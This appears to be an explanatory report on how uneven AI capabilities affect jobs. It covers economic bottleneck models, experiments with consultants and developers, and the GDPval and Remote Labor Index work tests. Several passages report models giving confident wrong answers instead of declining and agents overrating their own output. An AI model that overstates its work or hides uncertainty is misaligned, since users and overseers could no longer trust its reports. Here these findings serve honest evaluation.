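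Weak steps also limit speed. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, and AI can do eight hours of that work. If AI is ten times as fast as a person, the job takes 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 hours, making it about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if AI took no time at all, the remaining two hours would limit the speed-up to a factor of five. Reducing the human share from a fifth to a twentieth would raise that limit to 20. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

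Bottlenecks can limit real work less than this. In Benjamin Jones's model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. Bottlenecks are weaker when a field can make up for slow steps by doing more of the fast ones. For instance, a chemist with unlimited computing might simulate more compounds and synthesise fewer. The soft-minimum formula in the previous section also allows this trade-off.

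### The O-ring model

Economists usually trace the O-ring model to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* applies the idea to single jobs. For example, a cook who follows only most of the steps in a recipe is not much use.

If the qualities of the steps multiply, improving one step is worth more when the others are good. In the ten-step job, raising the weak step from 60% to 99% adds 36 percentage points to the chance of success if the other nine steps are at 99%, but only 5 if they are at 80%. Better machines on some steps can therefore make skilled people more valuable on the rest. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) argue in *The Remainder Effect* that automation displaces workers from some tasks and raises the return to skill on those that remain.

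In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add that when AI automates some tasks, workers can spend more time on the rest. Suppose a job consists of drafting and negotiating contracts, and is worth $400 a day when both tasks are done perfectly. Suppose also that the quality of the worker's output on each task equals the share of the day spent on it. Without AI, the worker splits the day evenly and produces 0.5 × 0.5 × $400 = $100. If AI drafts the contracts, the worker can negotiate all day.

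| AI's quality at drafting | AI's quality at negotiating | AI alone | AI and worker | Worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | $108 | $360 | $252 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | $120 | $400 | $280 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | $216 | $360 | $144 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | $324 | $360 | $36 |

Even an AI that drafts worse than the worker, with a drafting quality of 0.3, would raise output from $100 to $120. Comparing the AI and the worker on drafting alone would miss the benefit of the freed time. A field experiment in supermarkets supports this part of the theory. According to *Automation Enables Specialization*, cashiers who scanned purchases faster took longer to collect payments, and automation led workers to put more effort into the tasks they kept. Scanning groceries is much simpler than negotiating contracts, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

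Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that common indices of how "exposed" jobs are to AI overstate displacement. These indices add up a job's automatable tasks as if automating each one removed a proportional share of the job. The contract job would be rated half exposed once AI could draft, even though the most the firm would pay its worker has risen from $100 to $252.

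The worker may not receive that money. If many people can negotiate, competition for the job will keep the wage down. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* explains that technology can lower wages when it takes over the tasks that required the most expertise, and raise them when it takes over the tasks that required the least. If drafting was the task that required years of legal training, the worker's wage could fall even though the firm earns more.

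### Weak links in the whole economy

The economist Charles Jones extends the argument from jobs to national output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, reports that infinite productivity in software would raise GDP by only about 2%. The logic is the same as in the ten-hour job. If software accounts for 2% of the work and its cost falls to zero, output rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 1.02.

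Automation has still mattered over long periods, accounting for around half of past growth according to the talk. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. At 3 points a year, a machine becomes about 80% more productive relative to a person over 20 years. Much of the gain from automating a task therefore comes well after the machine takes it over.

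Critics mostly dispute the dates. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites Jones and Tonetti's paper for 4% higher output by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, says that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to come sooner than Jones allows. Someone can accept the weak-link mathematics and still expect rapid growth if they think AI's weak abilities will improve soon enough, since the mathematics alone can't settle when that will happen.

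Jones also warns that weak links may speed up the risks of AI while slowing its benefits. A financial system works only if every link holds, so an attacker needs to break only one. An AI system that is superhuman at software engineering could help with such an attack even if its abilities are too uneven to run a bank.

### Complement or replace

These models suggest the hypothesis that an uneven system makes workers more valuable, while an even one replaces them suddenly. A version of the first claim goes back to the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who argued in 2022 that developers should work on problems "easy for machines and hard for humans" (quoted in Ide and Talamàs, 2026, *The Turing Valley*).

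In the contract example, the worker's contribution rises from $252 to $280 when the AI's drafting quality improves from 0.9 to 1.0, but falls when its negotiating improves instead. If the worker costs $100 a day, the firm keeps the worker until the AI's negotiating quality passes about 0.72, then does better without one. Up to that point, progress in negotiating changes neither output nor employment, so a forecaster who watched only those figures would get no warning of the job loss.

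Employment of bank tellers followed a similar pattern. The Congressional Research Service notes that cash machines coincided with more bank branches and more tellers, whose work shifted from handing out cash to explaining financial services. Teller employment fell as more banking moved online. Online banking covers much more of the job than cash machines, which could do only one part of it. This is one occupation, though, and other changes in banking could have contributed.

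#### When a more even system raises wages

Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs tested the hypothesis in a formal model and found an exception to it. In *The Turing Valley* (2024, last revised July 2026), solving a problem requires enough knowledge in each of two dimensions, and AI knows more than people in one and less in the other. AI attempts every problem first and passes the ones it can't solve to a person. Computing power is plentiful and human time is scarce, so the gains from working together go to the person as wages. The wage is proportional to the share of passed-on problems that get solved.

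In this model, improving AI in its strong dimension always raises the wage. It removes problems that the person could not have solved, so a larger share of the remaining problems are solved. The effect of improving AI in its weak dimension depends on whether the person can build on AI's partial solutions.

The table shows an invented case with 100 problems. The AI improves in its weak dimension and can then solve 20 more of them alone. The person used to solve five of these 20, and before the improvement neither the person nor the AI could solve the other 15 alone.

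| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves alone | 60 | 80 |
| AI passes to the person | 40 | 20 |
| Solved after passing on, if the person has to start again | 20 (50%) | 15 (75%) |
| Solved after passing on, if the person can build on AI's work | 36 (90%) | 16 (80%) |

If the person has to start each problem from scratch, the wage rises by half, because most of the problems that AI took over had been wasting the person's time. If the person can build on AI's work, the wage falls, because the person and AI could already solve those 15 problems together, so AI takes over only productive work.

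The paper's January 2026 version emphasised that labour income could be highest under a deliberately jagged AI, provided that people can build on its partial solutions and are strong enough in their own dimension. The July version instead emphasises the case in which making AI less jagged raises wages.

Which case applies probably varies by occupation. Ide and Talamàs quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who says that AI tools for mathematics "either succeed or they fail" and have been bad at making partial progress. An editor, by contrast, can easily improve a flawed draft, so a more even system is more likely to lower wages in editing.

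The example also shows a problem with the common practice of measuring people's contribution by comparing teams with AI alone. In the case where the person starts again, the team's total rises from 80 to 95 problems and AI's own total rises from 60 to 80. The person's apparent contribution therefore falls from 20 problems to 15, even though the wage has gone up. An experiment using this measure could make people seem less important when an hour of their time has become more valuable.

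#### How sudden replacement would be

Jobs can disappear suddenly even when AI ability improves gradually. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study based on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output, finds that systems are unlikely to go from performing poorly to outperforming workers on a narrow set of tasks within a year. The firm in the contract example would still let the worker go all at once, because its decision depends on crossing a threshold.

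Flexible wages would make the change more gradual. As AI's negotiating improved, the worker could accept lower pay and keep the job until the pay became too low. Firms also differ in their task mixes and costs, so they would not all reach the threshold at once. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models firms that combine human and AI capability profiles, gives conditions under which employment changes continuously as AI improves. It also describes a case in which a firm run entirely by machines would gain nothing from hiring people, even at the lowest wage they would accept.

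Tasks that still require people do not necessarily pay well either. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), labour stops being scarce once automation passes a certain threshold, even though people still have to perform some tasks. Pay for these few tasks can be low if nearly everyone competes to do them.

### Checking and redesigning the work

Ide and Talamàs assume that AI recognises its own failures and passes them on to a person. But language models often give wrong answers confidently, so the person has to check every answer. Suppose a check takes a tenth as long as solving a problem. In the table's first column, checking all 100 answers takes as long as solving ten problems, which adds a quarter to the time the person spends on the 40 problems that AI passes on. In the second column, the same checks add half to the time spent on the remaining 20. Checking takes a larger share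 of the person's time as the system improves, unless the system also gets better at recognising its mistakes.

Gans includes the cost of checking in his model. A check reveals how reliable the system is on the task, and the worker then uses or ignores the answer. When using answers unchecked only just breaks even, this information is worth about 0.34 on a scale where a perfect answer is worth 1. At a quarter of that knowledge density, it is worth about 0.09, because the worker ends up ignoring most answers. At four times the density, it is worth about 0.002, because almost every answer is good enough. Mandatory review is therefore most valuable for systems that are nearly good enough to use without it.

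These values are upper limits, since Gans assumes that a check is always correct and costs the same for every task. In practice, the answers that most need checking may also take the longest to check. In the model, workers sometimes hand a task to AI to save themselves effort, even when the firm loses by it. Workers who use AI only for tasks they consider safe use it too little, because they never find out that a new version has become reliable at other tasks.

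Checking can also change which steps a firm gives to AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps and lets the firm assign neighbouring steps to AI as a "chain". For example, a job might have three steps, of which AI does the first and third well. A person needs five minutes to do the second step, and ten minutes to check AI's work each time it comes back. If the person does the second step, they have to check AI's work twice, and the job takes them 25 minutes. If AI does all three steps, the person checks once at the end and spends three more minutes correcting the second step, for a total of 13 minutes, so the firm gives the second step to AI even though the person does it better.

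Both the number and the order of the steps therefore matter. If AI is good at five steps in a row, one check may be enough, but if those steps alternate with human ones, the job needs five checks. Demirer and colleagues found in data on existing automation that, as this predicts, AI is more likely to perform a step when it also performs the neighbouring ones. A forecaster who waits for AI to match people at every step could predict automation too late.

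The contract example assumed that the firm could redesign the job at no cost. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* includes one cost of redesign, which arises because workers who split a job must each reconstruct what the other has already done. In that model, automation tends to split a job if the machine has standardised interfaces, because anyone can then work from its output, but tends to widen the job if operating the machine requires the worker's knowledge of the context.

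Redesign is also harder when a system's strengths keep changing. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* points out that companies could judge software engineers in 2025 by how well they wrote code, until AI coding tools took over much of that task. A firm that redesigns its jobs around AI's current weaknesses may have to redesign them again after the next release. The models that assume a single, fixed change in AI leave out this repeated redesign.

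## Experiments on people who work with uneven systems

The economic models differ in how much they assume workers know. Gans assumes that users can't see how reliable a system is on the task in front of them, while the firm in the contract example knows exactly which tasks AI does well. Experiments can show which assumption is more realistic. If people can tell where an AI system is weak and are free to ignore it, giving them access to it should not make their work worse.

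### Consultants with GPT-4

Access to GPT-4 made some work worse for consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2023 experiment with 758 of them that the phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from. Each consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The experimenters then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after receiving training videos and documents on how to write good instructions for it.

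About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. The project had 18 tasks, from brainstorming ideas to drafting a press release. The other half used a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders to advise an imaginary company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth, a question with one right answer.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
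|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe project: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe project: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: persuasiveness, from 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe project, consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better answers. Those who had done worst on the baseline task gained the most. On the brand case, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right, averaged over the two AI groups.

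Because assignment was random, differences in skill are unlikely to explain these gaps. The consultants could have ignored GPT-4, so if they had all recognised that it was misleading them on the brand case, they would have been right about as often as the group without it. Instead, access lowered the share of right answers by roughly 20 percentage points. The consultants probably weren't relying on GPT-4 to save time, since BCG doesn't reward finishing before the deadline.

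The experiment doesn't show how often consultants meet tasks like the brand case. The researchers designed that case to make GPT-4 fail and adjusted it over several rounds of testing. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer, and GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when it had all the material. The 19-point loss is therefore the result for one deliberately chosen task. The consultants also never had to say which tasks GPT-4 could and couldn't do, so the experiment measures that judgement only indirectly, through their results.

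Graders who didn't know the right answer rated recommendations written with GPT-4 as clearer and better argued than those written without it, even when the recommendations were wrong. A manager who reads such work without redoing the analysis would therefore be less likely to notice a mistake.

The frontier between the two kinds of task describes GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues say that a new model may bring any task inside it. The journal version appeared almost three years after the version of GPT-4 it describes, so a buyer should not use it as a list of what AI can't do. The finding about people may last longer, because it depends only on a system being good at one task and misleading on another that looks similar.

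### How people judge what a system can do

People have to guess at most of a system's abilities from a few answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

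For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change participants' estimates for the other. A wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change their estimate, and failure on an easy question lowered their expectations for a hard one more than success raised them. These are sensible ways to judge a person, but they work badly for an uneven system. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly tracked which positions three football players held after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical question.

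A better system can be wrong more often in use. In an example from the paper, one system can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first system's limits asks it ten arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The same user assumes the second system is good at all mathematics and asks it ten questions in each of the three subjects. It gets 20 right and ten wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the ten undetected errors do.

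Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real systems. They trained a small language model to predict people's judgements and compared the predicted beliefs with the systems' answers. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when errors in both directions counted equally. When trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as doubting a right one, GPT-4 came last. The researchers interpret this as a sign that larger models can create false confidence.

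The ranking is weak evidence for that interpretation. With errors weighted so heavily, the score is almost the same as people's average doubt about the questions a system gets wrong. It was 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best system, so people would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed, and the best system about 61%. The estimates come from 500 pairs of questions, too few to conclude much from a one-point difference. More importantly, people would have trusted all eight systems too much on the questions the systems failed.

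#### Whether easy tasks are safe

A cautious user might avoid the problem by giving AI only easy work. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, using 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM families. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and everyday text processing, such as rearranging a schedule. The researchers scored each question's difficulty by the share of people they expected to fail it.

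Models got worse as questions became harder for people, so human intuition about difficulty was useful. But models made mistakes even on the easiest questions, where no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on medium and hard questions. The only near-exception to this imperfect accuracy on easy questions was in science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

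Newer models also declined to answer less often. Early ones often produced something that wasn't an answer, which at least alerted the user. GPT-4 almost always answered, so more of its failures looked like plausible answers. The people asked to check the models' answers, most of them non-experts, often accepted wrong ones. They checked reliably only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where checking takes little effort.

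The models in the study date from 2020 to 2023, and none used external tools or long reasoning. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that such failures still happened in 2024, but not how often. We also can't use them to determine whether a current model has a range of easy tasks on which it is safe.

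In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), people rated their success with a chatbot before and after tasks such as recreating a target image. The paper concludes that users' evaluations reflect their expectations more than the system's performance. If so, users may be slow to correct mistaken beliefs about a system through experience alone.

### Developers and the time they thought they saved

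The gap between belief and performance was especially clear among experienced programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features, in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

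Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, with or without AI. Like the consultants, they were free to work without AI, yet they used it on about five in six of the tasks where the rules allowed it and the researchers had usable recordings.

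Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers' overoptimism, their deep knowledge of their own projects, the size and complexity of those projects, AI's unreliability, and its lack of information about unwritten rules and context. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They lost more time on the tasks they knew best. A new employee on the same project, or the same developer on an unfamiliar one, might well have saved time.

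Some developers may also have chosen to accept some of the lost time. Several said that working with AI took less effort, and a person may reasonably accept a slower method that is less tiring. That could explain why they kept using AI, but it doesn't explain why they thought they were faster.

#### The follow-up

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, involving ten of the original developers and 47 new developers (METR, 2026). The original developers now took 18% less time with AI than without it, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't prove that AI saved time.

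METR thinks the real time savings were probably larger, because the developers who expected the most from AI tended to stay out of the trial. Many no longer wanted to do half their work without it, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

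Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to eight of them and cuts the other two to one hour each, so it reduces the total from 100 hours to 82, a saving of 18%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the trial will measure no saving.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) explores how large the distortion might be. It starts from an overall speed-up of 6% in METR's data. Adjusting for missing tasks and developers raises the estimate to 20%, but this is a rough upper scenario because the assumptions deliberately lean towards high time savings.

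Selection may have affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore overstate how much AI slowed the developers' work as a whole. But selection can't explain their misjudgement, because they made their forecasts for the tasks they submitted.

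Trials of this kind get harder to run as AI gets more useful, since fewer people will agree to work without it. METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, which would stop developers from holding back particular tasks but might discourage even more of them from joining. An employer that wants similar evidence about its own work would be wise to collect it before staff depend on the tools.

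### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. In an earlier experiment cited by Becker and colleagues, programmers built a simple web server 56% faster with AI. That task needed no knowledge of an existing project and probably resembled a lot of the AI's training data. The consultants' shoe project was also new to everyone. The developers in METR's first trial worked on tasks where they had the greatest advantage over AI, so AI could slow them down and still save a lot of time elsewhere.

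Estimates of AI's benefit also depend on what is measured. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast. Asked how much more valuable their work had become, they gave median answers of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people take on tasks that AI makes quick. A researcher who builds a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten has saved nine hours only if the dashboard was worth building in the first place.

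Both figures could be too high, because they rest on the same kind of self-assessment that the developers got wrong in 2025. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. The researchers also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. They could inspect public work from two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not represent technical workers in general.

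Gains for one person can also create work for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual output was still up, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. A trial that times only the code's author would miss most of this.

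Some people trust AI too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject good advice from AI. A general warning to be more sceptical would make their decisions worse. They would instead need to know when to trust the system.

### Training, profiles and stated confidence

The consultant experiment also tested one remedy by training a third of the participants to get better answers from GPT-4. The training slightly improved their work on the shoe project. On the brand case, however, they were right 60% of the time, compared with 71% for those who had GPT-4 without training. A gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if training made no difference, so the harm is uncertain, but there is no sign of a benefit. The training apparently did not make the consultants better at recognising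 bad answers. They also finished the case sooner than the untrained group, which suggests that they relied on GPT-4 more.

Showing people where a system is strong is closer to giving them its capability profile. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (*Beyond Predictions*, 2025) tried this with 272 people, who predicted whether a person described in a table earned more than $80,000 a year. The assistant was a simple statistical model, not a language model, and was right in 32 of the 40 cases (80%).

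| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The overall accuracy figure, which resembles a single benchmark score, helped very little. Information about the particular case helped more, as we would expect if people have trouble telling the AI's strong areas from its weak ones.

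But the improvement was modest. A participant who copied the AI every time would have scored 80%, and the best group got one more case in 40 right than that. The researchers also recruited the group without AI separately, so comparisons with it are less reliable than those among the four AI groups.

For four of the AI's eight errors, the extra information was misleading because it showed high confidence or high accuracy on similar people. Participants who saw the extra information followed these four errors more often than participants who saw only the prediction, and followed the other four less often. The information therefore influenced participants as intended, but its value depended on whether it was right.

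Other ways of presenting AI advice have had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its confidence or when it asked them questions about the decision. Showing them the AI's detailed reasoning did not noticeably change their reliance, although they found it helpful.

Zhou and colleagues suggest training language models to decline questions they are likely to get wrong, especially in areas such as medicine. Users then wouldn't have to remember a capability profile, but the model would need to identify those questions reliably. If it can't, the income experiment suggests that people will check its answers less in the areas where its confidence is misplaced.

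## Performance on samples of real work

Testers can also find out whether a system can do a job by giving it pieces of paid work and comparing the results with a professional's. Predictions from a profile are so uncertain because they depend on knowing which capabilities the work requires and how those capabilities combine. Testing on the work itself doesn't require that knowledge, but the results apply only to work that resembles the sample.

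Two tests of AI systems on real work gave opposite impressions in autumn 2025. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts rated 47.6% of the best system's work as at least equal to a professional's. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), the best system completed only 2.5% of projects to a professional standard, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*.

### How the two tests sample and judge work

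Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI built GDPval around the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. In each sector, they picked the five or so mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on work they had done, and other experts reviewed each task at least three times. The test leaves out physical work, as well as tasks that need proprietary software, conversations with other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge.

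The task instructions are detailed. For example, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces a task in which an audio technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The prompt lists each musician's equipment and specifies where the drummer's loudspeaker should stand.

Experts from the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took them over an hour on average. Two experts agreed only 71% of the time, so a system's exact score depends partly on who grades it.

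*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test made of real freelance assignments. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work the client paid a professional to produce. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $600 per project. Scale AI, which helped create the test, gives lower medians of 11.5 hours and $200, because a few large projects raise the averages.

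| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks, of which 220 are public | 240 projects |
| Kinds of work | 44 mainly digital occupations | 23 freelance fields, including 3D design, video and data analysis |
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours (public tasks) | 11.5 hours |
| Judges | Experts in the same occupation | Human evaluators who take the client's view |
| Success | At least as good as the professional's work | At least as good as the professional's work, and acceptable to a paying client |
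| Best result in the original study | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

### Why the results differ so much

The tests date from the same few months and both use professional work as the standard, so the gap must come mostly from differences in the work itself. Task length is probably not the main reason. Success on GDPval falls as tasks get longer, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* finds no such decline for longer RLI projects.

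One likely reason is that GDPval supplies so much context. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the short versions, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. An employer who wants results like those on GDPval therefore needs someone who already knows what the task involves and can write it down.

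RLI projects also tend to require specialised software and several finished products. One requires a floor plan with dimensions, furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. As in the economic models of linked steps, one bad part can ruin the whole project. If a project had five parts and a system matched the professional on each of them 47.6% of the time, it would do so on all five only 2.4% of the time, assuming the failures were independent. Real projects vary in their number of parts and failures tend to cluster, but the calculation shows that the two results can be consistent.

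Neither score measures how useful a failed attempt is. Patwardhan and colleagues had more experts rate GPT-5's work on tasks where it had lost to the professional. In nearly half of the new ratings, they judged the work acceptable but weaker, and in 23% they preferred it to the professional's. In another 29% they judged it bad or worse, including about 3% catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis. An employee can finish an acceptable draft, but a client who ordered a finished product may reject it.

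Checking the work also uses up much of the time that AI saves. The public GDPval tasks take an expert 404 minutes on average, and reviewing an AI's attempt takes 109 minutes. GPT-5 needed only about 4.5 minutes per task, which is 90 times as fast as the expert, but its win rate was 39%. If the expert reviews each attempt and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, the expert would have been slower than without AI. These estimates overstate the time needed, since experts can often repair a draft instead of starting over, but they also ignore the harm from catastrophic mistakes that the review misses.

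Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both tests to go along with real usefulness. But they think even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole digital profession, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained.

### Later scores

Scores on the RLI rose quickly in 2026. The Center for AI Safety published the last three results in the table in July.

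| System | Share of projects completed | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Import AI (2026) and The Decoder report a score of 16.1% for Fable 5, but the Center for AI Safety has since lowered that figure slightly. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July, so the best current systems would probably score higher.

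Part of the improvement comes from better software around the models. In the July tests, each system could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, because agents tend to overrate their own output. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two. If it had spent the full $150 every time, each successful project would have cost about $950, well above the average price of $600. The real cost was lower because many projects used less than the full budget, but a buyer would still save money by picking only suitable projects.

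Fable 5's score is nearly double that of Opus 4.8, which looks like a sudden jump. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* found gradual progress, but it tested only text-based tasks suited to language models, which leaves out most of the visual and audio work in the RLI. Progress could be more gradual on text than on images and sound.

Human judges are still necessary to measure this progress. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on four earlier systems. When it judged newer systems, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as human evaluators passed, though it still ranked the systems in nearly the right order. A good judge has to open the files in the right software and inspect them, which the systems being tested also do poorly. On the bathroom project, for instance, GPT-5.5 delivered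 a crude 3D model along with an attractive picture made separately with an image generator.

The 47.6% on GDPval is also out of date, but the newer ratings from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, use a different scale. Its version of the test compares AI systems with one another and gives them Elo ratings, like those of chess players. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 was sixth with 1830. With a 36-point lead, Opus 5.5 should win about 55% of comparisons between the two, but the margins of error are large enough that the lead could be due to chance. The scale is anchored to another AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so an employer can't use the ratings to work out how often any of these systems matches a professional.

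### Results by occupation and type of work

Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best systems they tested came close to experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every system did badly in some other sectors. Results for single occupations varied even more, but they are much less reliable. The public part of GDPval contains only five tasks per occupation, so the result of one task can change an occupation's score by up to 20 percentage points. Each sector has about 25 tasks, enough to show large differences between sectors but not to rank them all.

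The best model also depended on the type of output. GPT-5 did best on plain text, and Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every other kind of file, including presentations and spreadsheets. Graders praised GPT-5 for accuracy and Claude for layout. Some of GPT-5's formatting problems were easy to fix. Telling it to check the appearance of its files raised its win rate by 5 percentage points and eliminated the black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDFs.

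On the RLI, current systems finish in minutes some coding and digital art tasks that would take a person hours. They still fail at transcribing music and testing games that run in real time, although a skilled professional can do these quickly. An employer who assigns AI only the jobs that people do quickly could therefore give it tasks it fails at and leave staff spending hours on tasks it could finish in minutes.

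A similar contrast appears within a single newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solves 98% of the very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, but only 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. Most office workers would be far better at using a computer than at research mathematics. The two percentages don't measure the size of the contrast, because the tests differ in difficulty and OpenAI gives no human score for either. Its previous model scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0, so computer use is improving as well.

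### Similar overall scores, different profiles

Systems with the same overall score can behave very differently when they don't know an answer. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same score, 53, on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that month that when GPT-6 Astra didn't get a factual question right, it gave a wrong answer 51% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon did so 4% of the time, on a slightly revised set of questions.

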